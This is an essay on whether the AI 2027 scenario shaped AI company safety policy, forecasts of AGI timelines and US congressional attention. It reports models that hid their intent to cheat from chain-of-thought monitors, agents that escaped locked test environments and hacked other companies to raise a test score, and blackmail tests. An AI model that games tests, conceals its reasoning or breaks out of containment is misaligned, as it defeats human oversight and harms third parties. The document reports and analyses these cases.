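Yudkowsky's influence on the companies goes back further. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", crediting him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who now wants to stop these companies, but if the claim was even partly right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped create them.

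Companies can also take in these ideas by hiring people who already hold them. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about power-seeking AI, gave feedback on *AI 2027* and later joined Anthropic. Rudolf Laine wrote *A History of the Future*, one of the scenarios that the AI Futures Project said were good enough to win its prize for rival scenarios. By July 2026, he was working at the AI company Thinking Machines.

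### Keeping models' reasoning readable

If *AI 2027* changed safety priorities, the change should have begun after April 2025 and should involve subjects that the scenario stresses, such as whether people can read an AI's reasoning.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or another AI can check this text for signs of cheating or deception. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain lets its models think in a denser form that humans can't read, because this makes them more capable. OpenBrain returns to readable reasoning only in the slowdown ending.

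Researchers at the companies were working on chain-of-thought monitoring before the scenario existed. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it would not train the model to make its chain of thought comply with company policy, because it wanted to be able to monitor that reasoning. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment that did apply this kind of pressure. When they penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat on coding tasks, it often stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat.

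Anthropic published a study on 3 April 2025, the same day as *AI 2027*. Its researchers put hints in questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. The experiments must have been finished before the scenario was published, although the researchers' colleagues may have seen drafts of it.

The most prominent document, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), came three months later. In it, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues urged developers to measure how well they can monitor their models' reasoning, and to consider this when deciding how to train and release them. Korbak worked at the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Their co-authors included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Kokotajlo.

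Kokotajlo's name on the paper shows that he took part in the discussion, which a citation of *AI 2027* would not. But he had been working on the problem separately from the scenario. In November 2024, he and Abram Demski proposed splitting a model into two parts, one to reason and the other to write the answer. Training could then reward answers that please people without teaching the first part to disguise its reasoning.

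The July paper therefore continued existing work. *AI 2027* may have made the subject feel more urgent or helped a researcher explain it to a manager, but the published record doesn't show that it started any of this research.

### Disclosing what companies use internally

The scenario also stresses secrecy. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research, so the public first hears of Agent-4 through a leak. At that point, the most advanced AI most people know of is a cheap version of Agent-3. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would be unacceptable for the public to find out six months late that a company had automated AI research. He wants companies to report new capabilities when they develop them, along with what they expect next and any warning signs.

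He had asked for much of this before *AI 2027*. In October 2024, he and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is generally wary of AI regulation, proposed in *TIME* that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in a model they haven't released. Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, which would have made developers assess a very large model before using it themselves for anything beyond training and evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

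Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the law gives some of what Kokotajlo wants to officials but not yet to the public.

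The subject matter of SB 53 is close to the plot of *AI 2027*, and the scenario came out early enough to influence its main transparency requirements. Scott Wiener introduced the bill before the scenario was published but added those requirements afterward, in July 2025. However, he had already written SB 1047, and he based the additions on an expert report commissioned by Newsom, whose March 2025 draft called for more transparency. The law refers to that report and doesn't mention *AI 2027*. The scenario could have won over a legislator or an adviser, but the law's well-documented origins don't include it.

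Companies also changed their policies after *AI 2027* was published. On 15 April 2025, twelve days after publication, OpenAI updated its framework for managing severe risks, and the new version covered important AI agents that it used only internally. That left very little time to read the scenario, draft a policy and get it approved. In September, Google DeepMind extended its own framework to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. *AI 2027* is more likely to have influenced this change, which addresses the scenario's central danger and came five months after publication.

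But Google DeepMind was already thinking about that danger. It had published a long paper on AGI safety the day before *AI 2027* came out. Clark summarised the paper's main assumptions: AI may exceed human intelligence, very powerful systems could arrive by 2030, and AI may be able to automate AI research. He praised the company for its honesty but found the situation bizarre. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that it couldn't rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people, and calling this a long-term research challenge.

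Kokotajlo also helped change a policy at OpenAI, and his influence there is much easier to trace than that of *AI 2027*. When he left the company in 2024, he refused to promise never to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him millions of dollars in equity. After Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements that May, the company said within days that it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise. No comparable sequence of a specific demand, a public scandal and an almost immediate reversal connects *AI 2027* with a company's safety policy.

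### The July 2026 staff statement

The largest public sign of concern among company staff came more than a year after *AI 2027*, when more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026). The signatories want a slowdown to be possible in case it becomes necessary, which is a much weaker demand than an immediate halt.

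Their request closely resembles the crash programme on verifying a pause in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project had published 19 days before the statement. But on 21 July, between the two, OpenAI made the more alarming disclosure that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

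Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it led OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. He was reacting to an event at his own company that he would have had to deal with even if nobody had written *AI 2027*. The incident fits Barak's prediction that serious failures would become visible before a catastrophe, though these agents were trying to raise a test score, not hiding a long-term plan.

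Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he compared powerful AI to a country of geniuses and wrote that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He had used the same comparison in 2024, before *AI 2027*, to explain how much good AI could do.

The list of signatories helps only a little with attribution. akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saved the day the statement came out, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. At least three signatories, Bowman, Nanda and Carlsmith, had read *AI 2027* before it was public. All three had already worked on AI safety for years, which is probably why Kokotajlo's team wanted their comments.

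### What company records could add

Almost a quarter of the people on that list (267) signed anonymously, even though several of their companies' leaders signed by name. Public comments therefore probably leave out much of what staff think. Researchers could learn more from an anonymous survey, especially if they first asked staff what had changed their work and only later mentioned *AI 2027*. They could then compare those who named the scenario unprompted with those who recognised it from a list. They would also need to ask what each person was working on in March 2025, since someone who already studied deceptive AI may have enjoyed the story without changing their work.

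Internal documents would be better evidence of what the companies did. The most useful might be the dated drafts of Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and the comments on them. If they showed that in May an employee proposed the section on internal use and linked to *AI 2027*, that would be the strongest evidence so far that the scenario affected a company's safety policy. If the section was already in a March draft, the published scenario can't have been the cause.

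## Whether the scenarios changed beliefs about AI timelines

*AI 2027* has a year in its title, so one effect to look for is a change in when people expect AGI. Some people close to the scenario think there was one. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a review of the year for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin (2026) said that the massive coverage of the story "definitely shifted the vibes". Lifland told AXRP that many people had moved towards thinking "it could happen quickly". Neither gave figures, but many forecasters recorded their predicted dates at the time.

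### The most likely year and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 77% chance that AGI will come later.

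Many readers of *AI 2027* missed this distinction. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about it to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when the scenario was published, so anyone who took the title as Lifland's median was off by four years.

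When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The plot stayed in 2027 partly because, as Lifland told AXRP, shifting the whole story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting.

### What Metaculus forecasters expected

The forecasting website Metaculus has asked its users since 2020 when someone will announce the first general AI system. It defines one by four tests, which an AI could pass without being able to do all human work. The median forecast has swung widely:

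| Date of forecast | Median date for general AI |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 |
| *3 April 2025* | *AI 2027 published* |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 |

Wiblin reported the medians for the start of 2025 and January 2026, and Longterm Wiki recorded the one for March 2026. The rest come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In February 2026, when the median was still 2033, forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

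An interrupted time series is a standard way to test whether an event changed a measurement like this one:

1. Take the same measurement many times, before and after the event.
2. Fit a line to the earlier measurements.
3. Extend that line past the event, as an estimate of what would have happened anyway.
4. Compare the later measurements with the extended line, looking for a sudden jump and for a change in slope.
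5. Check what else happened at about the same time.

As an equation, this is:

M = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

M is the median forecast on date t, and T is the date of the event, here 3 April 2025. D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The slope before the event is b, the jump at the event is c, and the change in slope after it is d.

The method fails at the second step for the Metaculus figures. Only two of them come from shortly before publication, and the median moved about 15 months earlier in the seven weeks between them. If that trend had continued until late October 2025, the median forecast would have been that AGI had already arrived in early 2024. If we instead assume no trend, the median would have stayed at April 2030. The actual October median was 38 months later than that, whereas a persuasive story about AGI in 2027 should have moved it earlier.

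Some of those 38 months need no explanation, because a median moves later whenever time passes and nothing happens. In February 2025, forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. If the first 25 points were spread evenly, about 10 of them covered the period up to late October 2025. Once that period had passed without AGI, the other 90 points were all that remained, and the new median was the date by which the old forecast had reached:

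10 + 90 ÷ 2 = 55%

A straight line between April 2030 and April 2038 puts that at about November 2031. Up to half of the move could therefore have happened without anyone changing their mind about how fast AI was advancing. The group of forecasters also grew, from 1,499 in February to about 1,800 on Metaculus by late October, and some of the newcomers may have become interested because of *AI 2027*.

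These figures also have an eight-month gap, which could hide a temporary dip in the spring. Forecasts for an easier milestone, "weakly general" AI, help a little. In December 2024, the median date on Metaculus was 11 December 2026. By July 2025, three months after the scenario came out, it was 2 May 2027, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The date moved back by almost five months, but by the same arithmetic, the passage of time alone would have pushed it to about January 2028. Forecasters had therefore probably become somewhat more bullish about AI in those seven months. This is the best sign in the Metaculus figures of an effect like the one Wiblin describes, but much else happened in those months that could also explain the change.

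A proper test would use daily forecasts from January to June 2025 and a comparison question that new AI models should affect but *AI 2027* shouldn't, such as the best score on a benchmark by the end of the year. If the forecast date for general AI moved earlier in the days after *AI 2027* came out on 3 April, and the benchmark forecast didn't move, the scenario would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to measure the effect before 16 April, when OpenAI released its model o3. Trump had also announced sweeping tariffs the day before *AI 2027* came out, which could have made forecasters expect less investment in AI.

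### Other reasons for forecasts to move

Each large change in forecasts has at least one plausible cause besides *AI 2027*:

| Period | Direction | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Sooner | OpenAI's reasoning models; confident predictions by company heads |
| March and April 2025 | Unclear | METR's first graph of how long a task AI can complete; *AI 2027*; the release of o3 |
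| August to November 2025 | Later | Disappointment with GPT-5; reasoning models still poor at everyday tasks |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | Sooner | Much better coding agents; METR's faster trend; soaring AI revenue |
| November 2026 | Sooner | METR's report on the speed of progress at Anthropic |

Wiblin's review covers the first three periods. He first discusses the reasoning models, which suddenly seemed able to do things that earlier models failed at, then the predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and then *AI 2027*. He adds that the hype "ran a touch ahead of what people actually believed". His reasons for the later reversal are almost all technical. For instance, companies had improved their models by giving them far longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to repeat that increase.

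His remark about the vibes is therefore a claim about mood, and he may well be right. He works for the organisation that made the most popular video about the scenario, so he probably saw more of the excitement than most people. But the steepest known fall in the Metaculus median came before the scenario was public, and the median had risen by October.

In the follow-up, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin estimated that the year's events had shortened his own timelines by about a year. He gave five reasons, none of them a scenario: useful agents had arrived early, AI revenue had grown very rapidly, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research, Anthropic's large model Mythos had brought a jump in capability, and long thinking was cheaper than he had believed. He also observed that the mood around AI had "jumped up and down like crazy" since 2021, somewhat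 independently of the technology.

Other forecasters give similar reasons. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt cut his estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He calculated that the length of task AI could manage would have to double every 96 days, about twice as fast as the long-run trend, for AI to be reliable at month-long tasks by early 2028. Kokotajlo talked to Greenblatt that August and announced a later median of his own the next day.

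FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared the published AI timelines of several well-known forecasters. Most pushed their dates back during 2025, the year *AI 2027* came out, and everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Almost all of them would have known about the scenario because they follow AI closely, so if it shortened their timelines, other developments soon outweighed its effect.

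People can also change their forecasts for social reasons. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he thinks this was at least partly because he spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. A widely shared scenario could have a similar effect by making an early date seem normal. This would be hard to detect, because few forecasters acknowledge social influence as openly as Lifland does.

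### Experts, company staff and the public

Surveys can't show whether *AI 2027* changed beliefs about timelines, because the most relevant ones began after it was published. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Between June and August 2025, the panel rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. When the institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, the panel expected a larger effect. Because there are no ratings from early 2025, the increase shows only that the panel became more impressed with AI during a year of rapid progress.

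The panellists' forecasts were still far from the scenario's timeline. Asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

Anthropic surveyed its staff and the American public in August 2026 and published the results that October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Staff see unreleased models, and many of them joined because they expected rapid progress, so *AI 2027*, a story published in 2025, probably had little effect on their answers. The public's 39% is a large share, but nobody knows what it would have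 been before the story was published.

### How the authors changed their own dates

The AI Futures Project has published its members' medians for AGI, by which it means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
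| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The delay in 2025 came partly from events and partly from correcting mistakes. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal with finding problems in the model behind the original timelines, though he rejects titotal's broader case against this kind of forecasting. According to Wiblin, the team had also not accounted for AI research getting harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Including this pushed their dates back by one to two years.

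The team's forecasts moved earlier in April 2026 because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. The AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the task length AI would need to manage before it could automate coding, from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, that second change removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by just over six months. By August the forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

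A much bigger change came on 10 November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current speed-up. AI alone would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the real speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI would surpass the best human researchers at AI research before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In *AI 2027*, it happens in August 2027.

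The team published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors. METR's estimate is also uncertain, because other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests put progress at between 1.1 and 2.9 times its earlier speed. Ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR also concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

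Many other people revised their timelines that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, attributes this to METR's report. By his account, Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, though there were still many sceptics. On Metaculus, the AI Futures Project's update appears in a list of "key factors" for the general AI forecast. This is weak evidence that the update changed anyone's timelines, since the same list includes AI company heads realising that they have no reason to race.

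*AI 2027* may have had a subtler effect. Lifland and his co-authors used the scenario as a point of comparison, and "five months ahead of *AI 2027*" is easier to grasp than a multiplier of 1.7. People could therefore use it to interpret new evidence long after it has stopped persuading them on its own.

### The press and the authors' credibility

When the team published a new model at the end of December 2025, several newspapers reported that the forecasters were retreating from their predictions of doom. *The Guardian* wrote that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". *Inc.* claimed in a headline that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, although people survive until 2030 even in the scenario's race ending.

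On 27 January the AI Futures Project listed the errors in this coverage. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Others compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median-based figure from the new model, or presented Lifland's figures as Kokotajlo's. Comparing the 2027 in the title with Lifland's January median suggests a delay of about eight years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half. Lifland said the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029.

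The project shared the blame with journalists. It admitted that it "didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently", and its website showed results based on Lifland's figures by default, labeled as such. It has since switched to Kokotajlo's figures because he is the one journalists write about. A title without a year would have prevented much of the confusion but might have attracted fewer readers.

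Nobody seems to have measured whether the changes to the forecasts hurt the authors' credibility. The changes gave critics an easy argument, and Sacks was already saying in August 2025 that the pessimists' forecasts had failed. Ifeng's headline about the November 2026 update, roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", suggests that moving the date earlier can also look like backtracking. The damage seems to have been limited among people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz treated the November update as one of the two most prominent reactions to METR's report. But a reader could reasonably put less trust in any single date from a team whose forecasts had moved by years in both directions within 19 months.

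In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done better but were still too cautious, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, by its authors' own grading, so the newspapers that reported the delay were right about that. But the authors' record looks better by comparison, because most other forecasters had expected progress to be slower than it was.

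Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, and in FutureSearch's comparison he was the only forecaster whose timelines got shorter across 2025, so his results support a view he already held. However, he openly acknowledged his error in predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

His results are also better evidence about short-term progress than about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about timelines, because they disagree about what the scores mean. FrontierMath results therefore can't settle the disagreement Epoch gives as an example, between Lifland and the founders of the AI company Mechanize, who expect AGI much later than he does.

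## Tracing policy attention to its causes

American politicians talked a lot about losing control of AI in 2023, less in early 2025 and more than ever in September 2026. Each rise had several possible causes, and nobody can rerun 2025 without *AI 2027* to see whether Congress would have behaved differently. Political scientists often study events that happened only once, and one method they use is process tracing. They work out what steps would have led to the event if each explanation were true, then check the evidence for those steps.

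### How process tracing works

David Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests. Suppose the police suspect a man of a shooting in Boston:

- A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true. If the man was in Chicago that night, he didn't do it. If he was in Boston, so were many other people.
- A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very unlikely unless the claim were true, such as a witness who saw him holding the gun. If nobody saw him, he may still be guilty.
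- A straw-in-the-wind test is weaker than either. A recent quarrel with the victim makes his guilt slightly more likely.
- A doubly decisive test settles the matter either way. Clear footage from a camera that must have filmed the killer would do this.

The simplest hoop test for a claim that a text changed a policy is whether the officials encountered the text before they decided. A smoking gun would be a dated memo that cites the text and proposes the policy. The *WarGames* case comes fairly close to this standard, because several people saw Reagan ask about the film and dated records show what officials did next.

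Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think the four categories are unnecessary. They judge evidence by how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another, so researchers have to spell out the other explanation. In their example, detectives find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is the glove owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

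### Problems, proposals and political openings

A text can also reach officials long before they have any use for it. In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run mostly independently: problems that compete for attention, proposals that experts and officials have developed, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) explains that an issue gets onto the agenda when a policy entrepreneur joins the three streams during a brief opening called a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs often have their proposal ready before the problem appears. Kingdon built on an older theory, quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), in which organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

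The executive order that Trump signed in early June 2026 fits this account well. The problem was Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company limited access to it. The proposal, government testing of advanced models, had been around since at least 2023. The politics nearly failed when Trump pulled the order at the last minute. Transformer credits its revival a week later to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Sacks had tried to stop it. The order set up voluntary testing and gave the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities.

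In September 2026, Congress faced a problem and had plenty of proposals to address it, but no political opening to pass them. The House had only four working days left before the midterm campaign, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), none of the House bills seemed close to becoming law.

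*AI 2027* could have had little effect on policy in 2025, when the administration was deregulating, and then become useful once an AI company lost control of its agents. Kingdon's framework can explain that pattern, but it would fit equally well if the scenario had never mattered. The framework is also easy to apply loosely. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but counted only 334 as applying it.

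### Washington's attention since 2023

| Date | Attention to loss of control | What came shortly before or at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The White House questions AI company heads about safety | ChatGPT; an open letter calling for a six-month pause |
| July to December 2023 | Senate hearings and closed forums, including one on doomsday scenarios | A statement on extinction risk signed by AI company heads |
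| June 2024 | Mitt Romney and a few others press the issue after a Senate report mostly avoids it | A report for the State Department that warns of extinction |
| January and February 2025 | Attention falls as Trump repeals Biden's order | A new administration; DeepSeek's model |
| May and June 2025 | Vance says he has read *AI 2027*; four House members ask about AI beyond human control | *AI 2027*; Anthropic's blackmail tests |
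| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal propose a testing programme | The June hearing; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| April 2026 | A House roundtable on AI turns to "our own destruction" | Mythos |
| June 2026 | Trump's executive order; a House draft bill on the most powerful models | Mythos; new state laws |
| Early September 2026 | Sanders proposes banning superintelligence; dozens of members call for action | Escaped agents at OpenAI and Anthropic; a researcher's resignation |
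| Late September 2026 | Hearings on "rogue AI" and on a deal with China | The same, plus Amodei's call to slow down |

*AI 2027* can't have been what first drew Congress's attention to this danger, because the first two rows show that Congress had turned to it two years before the scenario existed. In *Politico Magazine* in 2023, Sam Hammond wrote that worries about AI had "suddenly seized Washington", and that the idea of a superintelligent machine working against its creators hovered over the rest. The statement on extinction, which The Progressive (2026) quotes, came from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so senators could learn that these leaders were worried without reading a story. In December 2023, an analyst invited to a Senate forum planned to urge policymakers to stay "clear-eyed in discussions around doomsday scenarios" (ITIF (2023)).

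Interest continued at a lower level in 2024. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that only a few lawmakers planned to press the issue. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that policymakers had begun to discuss AGI and wanted to know how likely its dangers were.

Anthropic's blackmail tests are a strong alternative to *AI 2027* as an explanation for the attention to AI takeover at the June 2025 hearing. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn both asked about the tests there, and Anthropic had published a larger set less than a week earlier. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman who worries that AI could become a "creature" with its own objectives, also uses such findings to argue for a bill. His office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* cites research on models that deceive, cheat and plot murder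 in pursuit of a goal.

Mythos is the most likely main cause of the policy activity in spring 2026. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* said Mythos revived Congress's attention to AI, which had been low since the Senate's closed briefings. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a familiar pattern, which includes no book or scenario: a company produces a frighteningly powerful model, officials scramble, states advance their own laws, and Congress then tries to set a national standard.

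Other harms also drew politicians' attention to AI, though mostly not to the risk of losing control of it. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, pointed to suicides linked to chatbots and to parents whose daughters were victims of fake nude images. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Chilson, Frazier and colleagues, 2025), he compared this to surgeons adopting anaesthesia faster than hygiene, because they could see a patient writhing in pain, whereas infections killed people weeks later at home. AI takeover would be an extreme case of a harm that nobody can see in advance.

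Fear of job losses is harder to separate from fear of takeover, because the same politicians often raise both. Sanders's *Wall Street Journal* article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* has a subheading saying that AI kills "jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". A supporter of his bills may care only about jobs.

Advocates and lobbyists pushed in several directions throughout the period. Beall, whose AI Policy Network lobbies on AI risk, spoke at both the June 2025 hearing and the April 2026 roundtable. In June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models, though it didn't want the government to be able to block a release. Altman met Johnson, Jeffries and Sanders that week. Lobbying and the influence of *AI 2027* can overlap, since a lobbyist can give a staffer a copy.

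### What lawmakers said they feared

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and policy experts. A news story on the website of one participant, the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), reports what the members raised:

| Member | Concern |
|---|---|
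| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots |
| William Timmons (Republican) | Pornographic fakes of real people |
| John McGuire (Republican) | AI refusing to let the military kill, on moral grounds |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | AI in the Iran war, energy use and the climate |
| Dave Min (Democrat) | Unrest if Congress doesn't prepare for AI's effects on people |
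| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Congress failing to set basic rules in time |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | Humanity engineering its own destruction |

Another member, Republican Eric Burlison, mostly praised the industry and asked how districts could attract AI companies. Many attendees also worried about Mythos.

Crane asked the panel whether anyone believed that the AI race might be leading to "our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but added that the government should seriously fund safety research. McGuire also worried about AI that doesn't do what people tell it to, but he feared that a model would be too reluctant to kill.

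If *AI 2027* had shaped these members' fears, some of them would probably have raised AI that automates its own research, deceives its developers or falls into Chinese hands. None of their reported concerns is about these. A year after the scenario came out, most of the fears they named were about things that AI was already doing or that voters might soon notice. This evidence is limited, because a journalist chose which remarks to include and members may avoid saying what worries them most.

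### Did AI 2027 put loss of control before Vance?

The claim that *AI 2027* put loss of control before the vice president passes its most important hoop test, since Vance said he had read it. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating such testimony as evidence that the person said it, then asking how likely the person would be to say it if it weren't true. Vance might have exaggerated to be polite to Douthat, but he also admitted that he hadn't listened to the podcast, and someone who only wanted to please his host would probably have left that out. He very likely read at least some of the scenario.

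The evidence is against a stronger version of the claim, that the scenario introduced Vance to the idea. He was a senator in 2023 and 2024, when Schumer held nine forums on AI and three AI briefings for all senators. Vance may have skipped them, but he dismissed worries about safety in his Paris speech in February 2025, so he had evidently heard some of those worries by then.

The most important claim for policy is that the scenario made Vance take the danger more seriously than he otherwise would have. Nothing in the public record comes close to strong evidence for this. A request from Vance to his staff in April or May 2025 for a briefing on misaligned AI would be strong evidence if it mentioned the scenario. His interview is only weak evidence, because he could have given the same answers about China without having read the scenario.

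### Did AI 2027 cause Congress's turn to AGI?

Whether *AI 2027* shifted policy attention depends partly on which shift people mean. It came out early enough to have influenced the June 2025 hearing, but that hearing involved only one committee. The LessWrong post *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026) counted roughly 20 of the 535 members of Congress as taking AGI seriously, and some of them were concerned only about losing a race to China. The count is rough, because one language model searched for each member's public statements and another scored them, and the search found nothing substantial for 151 members. Still, if the scenario had been enough to shift attention across Congress, more members should have been talking about AGI nine months after its publication.

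The much larger turn came in September 2026. On 3 September, Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence because, he said, the companies' leaders admitted they were losing control of their technology, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Five days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, though one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought that extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of those who made them.

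Lawmakers also cited the AI companies' security failures. In a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, members asked Johnson for hearings. They described three incidents in which Anthropic's models left their testing environment to hack another entity, and complained that the company missed this for months. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) also links the new proposals to cyber incidents.

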